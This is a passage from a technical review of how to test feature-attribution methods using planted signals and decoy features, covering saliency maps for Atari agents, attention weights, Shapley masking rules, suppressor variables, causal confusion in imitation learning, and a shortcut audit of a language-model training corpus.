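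This test is weaker than the others because it defines the accuracy available from the signal alone by comparing the network's prediction for one image with the label of another image that has the same signal. All such images share a label, so the result equals the network's full accuracy whether or not the network uses the signal. At r = 1, a network could classify using only the bird, and the formula would still give the watermark half the credit. A map outside the predicted range is therefore not necessarily wrong when r is close to 1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has counter-intuitive consequences.

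The attention test used 12,000 beer reviews. An attention layer computes a weight for each word position and uses the weights to combine the positions, and many people have read these weights as attributions. Zhou and colleagues gave each review a random label, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In two further versions, the articles depended on the label in only one half of the review, and Zhou and colleagues chose the articles in the other half at random. All the networks exceeded 97% accuracy. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' averages over 11 training runs, with each group's share of all words in brackets.

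| Where articles depend on the label | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | None present |
| First half only | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second half only | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

The networks could only have reached this accuracy by using the informative articles, yet on average these received less than a sixth of the attention. This was little more than their frequency would predict in the whole-review version, and three to four times as much as it would predict in the other two. When the information was in the second half, the uninformative articles received slightly more attention than the informative ones. One network trained on the "first half" version put all its attention on the informative articles, but this pattern did not persist in ten more runs, and the standard deviation for that version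 was 25.7 percentage points. A likely explanation for the low attention is that the layer beneath the attention reads the review in both directions and mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, so a high weight on "beer" may carry information from the "the" in front of it.

Rationale models, in which one part selects words from the text and another classifies using only those words, did better. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions, one with reinforcement learning and one with a smooth approximation of the selection. When all the articles were informative, nearly all the models selected them almost perfectly. The exception was a smooth model that had to select very few words and tended to take the first few in the review, which included some articles. When only the articles in one half were informative, the selections still consisted almost entirely of articles, but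 the reinforcement-learning version in particular missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones. The design guarantees that the classifier used only selected words, but it may not have used all of them.

### Hint pixels in Atari games

Planting a signal for game-playing agents goes back at least to Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their saliency method blurs a small patch of the current frame around a point (i, j) and measures how much the policy's output changes:

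S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original sequence of frames, I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and π_u is the network's output just before it becomes action probabilities.

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reasons. In three games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. These pixels encoded the move an expert agent was most likely to make. They trained "overfit" agents to imitate the expert with these hints on screen, and "control" agents in the same way but with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, showing the overfit agents responding to the hint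 pixels.

Thirty-one students also watched videos of two Breakout agents, one overfit to hint pixels and one control. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust was 35.5% without saliency maps and 58.1% with them. When asked what the overfit agent mainly used, most students named the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards.

In this experiment, good performance doesn't prove that the overfit agents used the hints, because the control agents reached human level from the game screen alone. The main evidence that the overfit agents used the hints came from the saliency method under test. That evidence has some value, because blurring the pixels is an intervention and the policy responded to it, but it isn't an independent check on the method.

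A different design would have made the hints necessary. Suppose the game swapped left and right at random on every frame, and one pixel showed whether the swap was on. An agent that ignored the pixel could not control its direction, so an agent that scored above the best achievable with random steering must have used the pixel.

Later work was less favourable to saliency maps for agents. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes the hint pixels as the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. It also reports that Nikulin and colleagues compared an agent's saliency with human eye movements in 2019, which tests for resemblance to people rather than correctness. In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen changed the game, for instance by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout, to test explanations that researchers had drawn from saliency maps. Many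 of the explanations were unfalsifiable or did not hold up, and Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

The experiments with hint pixels and birds used networks that are small by current standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest and shouldn't be used to rank methods today. But the requirement that the planted signal be necessary doesn't depend on the size of the network.

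### Making the mechanism known instead

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that designing the data is not enough to prove that a feature is used, because a trained network may use only some of the planted features. Their demonstration had two classes of one image each. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A trained network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the objects near the edges, but it classified only one correctly when shown only the objects in the centre.

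Two images are weak evidence, and either feature is again enough on its own. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee would not cover the central objects, because a network can perform perfectly without them. But Zhang and colleagues are right that even when a network must use a square, its performance doesn't show whether it uses the whole square or just the corners.

Their alternative is to set the network's weights by hand. Their main network has the task of finding which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It starts with a unit that detects whether a whole number x is greater than i:

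I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the unit for "greater than 5" from the unit for "greater than 4" gives a detector for exactly 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count the pixels. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Every pixel of a target colour affects the output equally, so the correct attribution for each pixel is known.

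On this network, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) found the relevant pixels but often scored evidence for the answer as evidence against it, or the reverse. LIME's results depended on how the image was divided into patches. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with a baseline of the background colour. Part of that improvement comes from the formula, which multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so background pixels automatically score zero with this baseline.

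Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check standard ways of evaluating attribution methods. They added channels that responded unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate a trained network that meets unfamiliar inputs. They ranked attribution methods with a standard measure that inserts pixels in order of their scores and records how the output changes. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking based on the known answer fell from 0.42 without the extra channels to 0.02 with them. For the equivalent measure based on deleting pixels, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This supports the suspicion that evaluation by deletion on natural images partly measures how a network reacts to unfamiliar images.

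An attribution method that fails on a hand-built network has a fault, or at least a setting that doesn't suit that network. Zhang and colleagues admit that their design does not fully resemble trained networks, so a method that passes may still fail on those. For a trained agent, the hand-built network is best used as a preliminary check.

Maier and colleagues use the game console, rather than the agent, as the system whose workings are known. They were partly following Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to recover how it worked, even with perfect data. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 as two differentiable programs. Both exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator on all 64 games tested.

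The demonstration traces the effect of the joystick in *Space Invaders*. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitesimal push doesn't change it. With the position smoothed, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Traced back from the cannon to the joystick, the gradient for moving right was +35.7 for the right input, −35.7 for left, and zero for up and down. Tests of agents with discrete inputs can therefore give a gradient of zero even for an input that has complete control.

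These gradients explain the console's behavior, not a player's. Maier and colleagues say that they neither study a learned agent nor rank attribution methods. Knowing every operation of the console could help an experimenter check that a planted signal has no other route to the screen, but it would not show whether a trained policy uses the signal.

### Measuring the trained network's response

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and obtain the correct answer by changing its inputs. They build on FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on the combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. They use ablation, which means removing a part and taking the drop in the network's output as that part's correct score. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network is already familiar with such images.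 They apply the same approach to black-and-white silhouettes, to sequences that record the distance from a bird's centre to points around its outline, and to tables with three numerical features. For the tables, they divide each feature's range into 100 steps and lower the feature by one step. They tested nine attribution methods and report significant limitations.

This approach doesn't need an accurate network. The model for the sequences had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.63, far too low for most performance guarantees, but its response to a missing wing can still be measured. The approach also measures the size of each effect, which a performance guarantee doesn't.

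Like ablation, the answer key mishandles redundant features. If either of two parts is enough to identify a bird, the key gives both a score of zero, and Shapley values that divide the credit between them would count as an error. In the tables, a one-step change is close to a gradient and can likewise understate a feature's importance where the output has flattened out. Interventions like these are convincing evidence that a network responds to a feature, but the scores they produce are less convincing as the only correct ones.

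### What a high return leaves open

A return above the ceiling proves that the agent uses the planted signal in at least some decisions, but not that it uses it in every decision. Imagine a four-bit agent that follows S when T = 1 and follows D when T = 0. It earns 2.5 in half the episodes and 2.4 in the other half, for an average of 2.45. This is above the ceiling, so the agent must use S. But when T = 0 its actions do not depend on S, so an attribution method that gave S no credit for those decisions could be right.

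The guarantee also implies only a minimum for how much the return depends on S, and this minimum is again an inference. If the agent receives a substitute for S that contains no information about S beyond what the other features provide, it is in effect an agent without S and cannot average more than 2.4. An agent that earned 2.5 must therefore lose at least 0.1. The actual loss is 0.5 if the substitute is a coin flip and 0.18 if it is a random draw that matches D 90% of the time.

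A high return also doesn't show that the agent uses S alone. The agent that earns 2.45 also uses D, so D could not serve as a decoy in a test of that agent. An agent could even use D and still earn a perfect 2.5. To earn 2.5, it has to move exactly when S = 1, but left and right give the same reward, so it could go left when D = 1 and right when D = 0 without changing its return.

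## Decoy features and how to show that they are not used

An agent can earn a perfect return and still use the decoy feature D, so showing that a decoy is unused takes a different kind of evidence from showing that a planted signal is used.

### Two meanings of "decoy"

This section follows researchers who use "decoy" for a feature that should get no credit. Others use it for a cue that a model can learn to rely on during training but that fails later. The best-known example of the second kind is Decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez made from a standard set of handwritten digits in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). They put a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network scored 99.6% on the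 training images and 55% on the test images. On the original digits, the same kind of network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing.

The network had learned to use the square, so a correct attribution method credits the square, and a method that credits only the digit is wrong. Once a model uses a cue, that cue is a signal for the model, even if its designer called it a decoy. A later version in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) has a square in all four corners, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 72.5%.

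A designer can therefore only propose a decoy, because whether the network uses the feature depends on training. Ross and colleagues also made small colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Both rules were perfectly accurate, but the networks consistently learned the corner rule, so the top-row pixels were decoys even though they predicted the label equally well. The evidence for this came from gradients and LIME, so a test of those two methods would need a separate check that the top-row pixels were not used.

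Ross and colleagues also made the network use the top-row rule by penalizing large gradients at the corners. This is a useful way to produce a decoy on purpose. But the network may still respond to a larger change at the corners, even if the gradient there is small.

### Kinds of decoy

Different decoys catch different faults. The table shows how to add each kind to the four-bit corpus, or to an image version of it.

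| Kind | How to make one | What credit to it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Add a coin flip unrelated to everything else | Random error in the scores |
| Proxy | Add a noisy copy of S, such as D | Correlation with a used feature |
| Copy of the outcome | Add a column to the log that records the reward | Prediction of the reward after the fact |
| Noisy copy of a hidden common cause | Hide L and show a noisy copy of it | Correlation that no visible feature explains |
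| Salient but uninformative | Draw the coin flip as a bright patch | Sensitivity to how the input looks |
| Suppressor | Add noise to the reading of S, and a sensor that measures only that noise | Use without any correlation with the reward |

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) compared the first four kinds. FADO is a neural network that takes a table of data and estimates how much the outcome would change if someone raised each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Flaxman and colleagues took real data with 4,802 rows, sampled eight columns at a time, simulated an outcome and added decoys with a true effect of zero. The table gives the average size of the estimated effects, in standard deviations of the outcome, for 40 simulations with linear outcomes and a hidden confounder.

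| Decoy | FADO | Each feature's correlation alone | Regression on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Proxy | 0.392 | 0.795 | 0.011 |
| Copy of the outcome | 0.350 | 1.970 | 1.331 |
| Noisy copy of the hidden confounder | 0.753 | 1.041 | 0.371 |

All three methods pass when the decoy is pure noise, so a test with only that decoy would have found nothing wrong. Regression also handles the proxy, because its inputs include the real causes, which account for the correlation, but it fails badly on the copy of the outcome. FADO's estimates for proxies ranged from 0.18 to 0.53 across six settings, which is hard to reconcile with Flaxman and colleagues' conclusion that it sets them to zero.

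These estimates concern effects in the world, which can differ from what a model uses. Flaxman and colleagues added decoys to data from a real experiment in which a retailer sent marketing e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. One decoy was a noisy copy of the outcome. A tree-based classifier predicted visits almost perfectly, and SHAP ranked the copy first. FADO also estimated a large effect for the copy (+1.03), but almost none for the e-mail (−0.01). Changing the copy would not make anyone visit, so FADO's estimate for it was wrong. SHAP's ranking correctly described the classifier, which could hardly have been so accurate without the copy.

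Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give each feature one of four roles. A signal enters the formula for the outcome. A redundant feature is the partner of a signal, and the formula uses the average of the two. A proxy correlates with a signal but is absent from the formula, and a null is independent of all other features. They calculated the correct importance of every feature exactly in 48 scenarios, which include correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 within each pair.

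Only the null scores zero under every definition of importance they consider. In one of their examples, the outcome is Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal variables, and Q is a proxy for Z. If Q and Z have a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give the following scores:

| Feature | Predictive value alone | Value added to the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
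| Z | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

Q's Shapley value is 0.135 because anyone who knows W but not Z can use Q in place of Z. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen rightly say that this credit is not an error, since this Shapley value measures predictive information. Conditional masking can credit D for the same reason. Pure noise is the safest decoy because the definitions agree that it should get no credit, but it is also the easiest test for a method to pass. An experimenter who uses a proxy as the decoy has to say in advance what the scores should measure.

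### Features that merely stand out

An attribution map may highlight an object because it is bright or has sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of this dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared.

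They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, to the same test images with and without the watermark. For each map they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3%.

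The networks themselves differed much more. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained with the informative watermark had an AUROC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 when the watermark became uninformative. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark stayed at about 0.89 on all the test sets.

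This does not prove that the second group ignored the watermark. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that, because the watermark covers part of the picture, a good network may have to detect it to identify what is behind it. Even networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but only 0.85 on images where most dogs had one. The watermark must have affected their outputs, so some of the attribution it received was probably correct.

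The objection doesn't explain why the scores were nearly the same for networks that depended on the watermark to such different degrees. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding so that brighter pixels had lower numbers, which leaves the picture unchanged, and retrained the networks. Performance was about the same, but the watermark now lowered the ratio under gradient-based SHAP instead of raising it. Scores that reverse with the coding are a poor guide to what a network has learned. The test would be easier to interpret with a network that had been separately shown not to depend on the watermark.

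### Suppressors

A suppressor is a feature that predicts nothing on its own but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, a car may have a camera that measures the position of the vehicle in front and a motion sensor that records only the camera's shaking. The sensor's reading contains no information about the other vehicle, but the car can subtract it from the camera's reading to remove the noise caused by the shaking.

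*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) sets this out with two features, building on work by Haufe and colleagues. Let s be the quantity to predict and n the noise, with s and n independent:

x₁ = a·s + d₁·n

x₂ = d₂·n

y = s

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = a·w₁·s + (d₁w₁ + d₂w₂)·n

For this to equal s whatever the noise, the first coefficient must be 1 and the second must be 0. Hence

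w₁ = 1/a and w₂ = −d₁/(a·d₂)

The weight on x₂ is not zero, although x₂ is independent of y. The same result follows from the standard regression formula in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. If r denotes a correlation, the standardised coefficient of x₂ is

β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂·r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²)

When r_y2 = 0, the coefficient is still nonzero as long as x₁ correlates with both y and x₂.

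Now set a, d₁ and d₂ to 1 and let s and n be standard normal variables. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which explains half the variance of y. The best model with both features is x₁ − x₂, which is exactly right. Suppose that s = 2 and n = 1, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The scores for this model are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal masking | 3 | −1 |
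| Shapley value, conditional masking | 1.75 | 0.25 |

Every method gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution, though the two Shapley values have opposite signs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming et al., 2023) derives formulas for popular methods on a similar two-feature problem and also finds that several cannot give the suppressor zero attribution.

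Researchers disagree about whether this credit is an error. Wilming and others hold that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI* therefore criticizes SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and other methods for failing to reject suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model that diagnoses the disease from blood pressure has to adjust for age. A doctor who sees age rated as important might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people.

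Asking what the model uses leads to the opposite verdict. No model can explain more than half the variance in the example without x₂, so one that explains all of it must use x₂. Clark and colleagues support the association requirement, but they also write that optimal models must use suppressors. If the requirement is that each feature must be associated with the target on its own, then neither bit could be important in the earlier button-pressing example, even though the agent needs both bits to know when to press.

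The second verdict is the right one for testing reliance. A suppressor that the policy uses is a signal, so a method that scores it zero has failed to detect a signal. The doctor's mistake is to read a score about the model as a fact about the disease. A suppressor is a good decoy only in a test of which features carry information about the reward on their own.

### Changing the decoy while the signal stays fixed

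To test directly whether the policy uses D, the experimenter changes D, keeps S, T and L fixed, and compares the policy's action probabilities. The four-bit agent has eight combinations of S, T and L, so eight comparisons are enough. The experimenter should compare the full probabilities, not just the most likely action, which can stay the same when its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

The test has to include observations where the decoy D and the signal S disagree. Replacing D with a fresh draw that matches S 90% of the time keeps the data realistic, but it changes D in only 18% of cases. Flipping D every time gives a pair of observations, the original and the flipped copy, and D agrees with S in exactly one of them. Both kinds of observation occur in training, so neither is unfamiliar to the policy.

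A second test runs the agent in episodes where D is an independent coin flip and measures the return. The table shows the results of both tests for four agents.

| Agent | Return in the original corpus | Return when D is a coin flip | Does flipping D change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows S | 2.5 | 2.5 | Never |
| Follows D | 2.4 | 2.0 | Always |
| Follows S if T = 1 and D if T = 0 | 2.45 | 2.25 | If T = 0 |
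| Moves if S = 1, and uses D to choose left or right | 2.5 | 2.5 | If S = 1 |

Breaking the link between D and S widens the gap in return between the first two agents to 0.5, but the first and last agents still can't be told apart by their returns, because the last agent uses D harmlessly. D is a decoy for the return in both of these agents, but it is a decoy for the actions only if the agent passes the flip test.

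For agents with larger observations, the experimenter has to sample comparisons instead of making all of them. If D affects the action only in rare situations, a random sample may miss them, so the experimenter should also include situations in which D would be useful. If the agent has memory, the value of D at one step may affect an action several steps later, so the experimenter has to change D throughout a recorded episode, replay the other observations unchanged, and compare the action probabilities at every step.

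### Imitation learners that adopt the wrong cue

Good performance on held-out data is not evidence that an agent ignores a decoy feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies agents that learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings. One example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the imitator itself brakes. The light corresponds to a copied outcome, since it is an effect of the action the imitator has to predict.

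De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five control tasks and games, including Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In image inputs, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the imitators had nearly zero error on held-out recordings. In the tasks they plotted, imitators given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others, or never matched it. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

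They also cite results from Wang and colleagues for a simulated car that either did or did not receive the history of its own positions:

| Input | Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

These comparisons are good evidence that the extra information did harm, but because they involve separately trained networks, they don't show which decisions depended on it. Flipping the cue in a single trained imitator would show this.

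The expert and the imitator need different answer keys. Switching the dashboard light on would not make the expert brake, so the light is a decoy for the expert. If the imitator brakes in response to the light, it is a signal for the imitator. In that case, an experimenter who labelled the light a decoy based on the expert's behaviour would mark a correct attribution for the imitator as wrong.

Their remedy is to train a network with an on–off switch for each feature. They set the switches at random during training, so that one network contains a policy for every subset of the features, and then choose a setting by asking the expert about disputed cases or by comparing returns. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the cue is known to be the previous action, and its method needs no access to the environment during training.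 In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the initial state of episodes to find out which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure never hides a feature that influences the expert.

The switches can also guarantee a decoy. When the switch for D is off, the network receives zero in that slot whatever the value of D, so its actions cannot depend on D. This makes the test easy for some methods, because the gradient for D is exactly zero. A decoy that the network could have used but learned to ignore is harder to verify, though more like the features people want attribution methods to handle.

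### A red box beside the target

*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025) places a potential decoy in a simple grid world. An instruction told the agent whether to pick up a red, green or blue ball. A red box was next to the correct ball, next to a wrong ball, or absent. The agents trained on some of these arrangements and also encountered unfamiliar ones. Over five random seeds, policies built from decision trees earned more reward than neural networks in all three arrangements.

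Fuhrer and colleagues then calculated SHAP scores for the final action of one successful episode in which the box stood next to the target, a red ball. For the tree-based policy, the target and the instruction had the highest scores, and the box scored close to zero. For the neural network, the cells around the target mattered most, and the instruction had a negative score. They conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations.

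The returns are better evidence for this than the SHAP scores, which describe one action and come from a method that itself needs testing with decoys. The returns still leave some doubt, because moving the box also changes which cells the agent can walk through, and an agent might do worse because the box is in its way. The trees and the neural network also received the observation in different formats, which could explain part of the gap between them. A cleaner test would change the box only in the agent's observation and leave the room as it is. If the tree-based policy's action probabilities stayed the same, the box would be a verified decoy for that policy.

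### What a failure to find reliance can show

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for an accidental cue in a synthetic corpus of about 700,000 multiple-choice questions, built to train language models by reinforcement learning. The corpus's makers created each question by hiding a passage from a real document and having a language model write the wrong answers. Since only the correct answer is original text, a model trained on the corpus might learn to recognise original text instead of solving the problem.

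Xin first checked whether the difference was detectable. A classifier that saw only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, had an AUROC of 0.562 over 315,499 answers, slightly better than guessing. On questions about code, its AUROC was 0.416. Ten of those questions were read by hand, and all had wrong answers that differed from the right one by a single small change, such as < instead of >.

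Xin then trained one copy of a small language model on the original questions and another on a control version, in which a second model had rewritten all the answers so that right and wrong ones had the same source. For code, the second model changed only the style, because a full rewrite might have corrected the deliberate errors. Xin tested both policies on three versions of 900 new questions. The third version used the rewritten questions, with one original wrong answer put back in each. The table shows each policy's accuracy. Guessing would give 0.25.

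| Training data | Original questions | Rewritten questions | One original wrong answer put back | Fall from second to third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Rewritten | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

Xin expected that if training on the original data had taught the first policy to use the cue, its accuracy would fall further than the second policy's. The first policy's accuracy fell slightly less, so Xin concludes that the cue was detectable but that the policy did not measurably use it.

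This is weak evidence that the policy ignored the cue. Training lasted only 60 steps with a batch size of eight, so each policy saw at most 480 of its 3,000 training questions. Both policies then scored below chance on the rewritten questions. A policy that has barely learned the task has also had little opportunity to learn a shortcut. Xin acknowledges the short training and the use of a single random seed.

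The numbers are also imprecise. The difference between the two falls in accuracy is −0.006, with a standard error of about 0.027 if the four accuracies are treated as independent, so the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.06 to +0.05. The versions share questions, which probably narrows this range somewhat. On the general science questions alone, accuracy fell more for the policy trained on original data, by 0.063 against 0.050.

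More basically, the third version may not test for the cue at all. In the training data, original human text marks the right answer. The answer that Xin put back is original only in that nobody had rewritten it, since a language model wrote it. A policy that had learned to prefer human text would therefore have no reason to choose it, and one that had learned to avoid the first model's style would do better on these questions, not worse. A suitable test would offer a human-written wrong answer beside a machine-written right one.

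The drop from the original to the rewritten questions is more relevant, because rewriting removes the human text from the right answer. The drop was 0.071 for the policy trained on original data and 0.066 for the other. This small difference is also little evidence that training taught the first policy to use the cue. However, rewriting may also have made the questions harder, and both policies could have preferred human text before training.

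The audit gives some reason to doubt that models pick up this cue quickly, but not enough to treat the cue as a verified decoy. To make the negative result more convincing, Xin could train another policy on questions with an obvious planted cue, such as a particular word in every correct answer, and run a similar test with that word in a wrong answer. If the test missed a cue that the policy was known to use, its failure to find reliance on a subtler cue would be very weak evidence that a policy ignores it.

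## Per-decision attribution under test

A per-decision attribution scores how much each feature moved the policy's output at one observation. For example, the four-bit agent goes right at S = T = L = D = 1. Flipping S would make it hold and flipping T would make it go left, while flipping L or D would change nothing. A method that explains why the agent went right should therefore credit S and T. The masking rule determines whether it should also give D exactly zero.

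### Choosing the output to explain

Most attribution methods explain a single number, but a policy produces a number for every action. Researchers usually choose either the probability of the chosen action or its logit, the raw score that the network computes before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

π(a | x) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the logit of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The gradient of the probability is

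∂π(a | x)/∂xᵢ = π(a | x) × [∂z_a/∂xᵢ − Σ_b π(b | x) ∂z_b/∂xᵢ]

When the agent is almost certain to choose action a, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so every feature, including the planted signal, gets a gradient close to zero.

Explaining logits avoids this but can credit a feature that has no effect on the action. Suppose a network for the four-bit agent adds L to all three logits. The addition cancels in the softmax, so L doesn't change any probability, yet the gradient of the logit for "right" with respect to L is 1. The perturbation saliency of Greydanus and colleagues also uses the outputs before the softmax, so it would also credit L. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as "right" minus "hold", removes anything that the network adds to both.

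### Gradients and integrated gradients

The four-bit agent only ever observes zeros and ones, but its network also has an output for values in between, and gradient methods use those outputs. Consider two formulas for the probability of going right:

f = S·T

g = S·T + S(1 − S)·D

The extra term in g is zero whenever S is 0 or 1, so f and g agree on all 16 observations. Their scores at S = T = L = D = 1 are as follows.

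| Method | Scores of S, T, L, D under f | Scores of S, T, L, D under g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.5, 0, 0.17 |
| Shapley value, marginal masking | 0.375, 0.375, 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.375, 0, 0 |

Every method passes on f. On g, the gradient misses the planted signal and integrated gradients credit the decoy. Both calculations are correct, since D does affect g when S is 0.5. But the agent never observes S = 0.5, and training on bits does not favor f over g. Both results are therefore failures if the goal is to find which bits the agent uses. The case for calling them failures is weaker for a feature such as speed, where intermediate values do occur.

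### Perturbation saliency and SARFA

Perturbation saliency also works on the action probabilities themselves. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, give the score as proportional to

E[ |π(x) − π(x′)|² ]

where x′ is a perturbed version of x. If the perturbation is a flip, S and T each score 2 for the four-bit agent, and L and D score 0. This passes the test.

However, the score is not specific to any one action. Suppose an agent goes right with probability 0.8 and holds with probability 0.2, and flipping a feature shifts the 0.2 from holding to going left. The feature scores 0.08 even though it does not affect the probability of going right.

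SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), which Puri and colleagues introduced in *Explain Your Move* (2019), addresses this. It scores features for one chosen action, and Zuo and colleagues describe it as removing the effect of perturbations on other, irrelevant actions. *Explain Your Move* includes a separate map for each of the top three moves in a chess position. To pass the four-bit test for "right", SARFA would have to credit S and T and give L and D nothing. It can also be tested with a harder decoy, a feature that the policy uses only to choose among the other actions.

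Zuo and colleagues compared both perturbation methods with VisionMask, a network they trained to draw the maps. One of their measures is meant to capture whether the highlighted parts of the screen are enough to make the agent take the same action. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA both scored 16.9%, while VisionMask scored 95.9%. In a highway-driving simulation, the method of Greydanus and colleagues scored 92.7%, SARFA 97.6% and VisionMask 98.1%. The comparison favours VisionMask because its training optimises almost exactly this measure. None of the six environments had a planted signal, so the scores cannot be used to tell which maps were correct.

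### Shapley values for going right

With marginal masking, the Shapley values for going right are easy to calculate. The agent goes right when S and T are both 1, which happens with probability 0.25 if both are hidden. Revealing that S = 1 raises this to 0.5, as does revealing that T = 1. Revealing both raises it to 1. If S comes before T, it therefore contributes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it comes after T, it contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average is

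φ_S = ½ (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.375

T gets 0.375 by the same calculation. L and D get 0 because revealing them never changes the probability. The scores add up to 0.75, the difference between the actual probability (1) and the probability when everything is hidden (0.25).

These numbers allow a stricter test than a ranking does. A sampling method that returned 0.70 for S and 0.05 for T would rank the right two features highest, but its values would be badly wrong.

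### How the masking rule decides the decoy test

The probability that the agent acts, by going left or right, depends only on S. At S = D = 1, the two main masking rules give the following values.

| Visible features | Marginal masking | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| S and D | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of S | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of D | 0 | 0.2 |

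The rules differ only when D alone is visible. Marginal masking still replaces S with a coin flip, but conditional masking draws S from the episodes in which D = 1, and S is 1 in 90% of those. Under conditional masking, revealing D first therefore raises the probability by 0.4, and revealing it after S adds nothing, so D receives an average attribution of 0.2 even though the policy never reads it.

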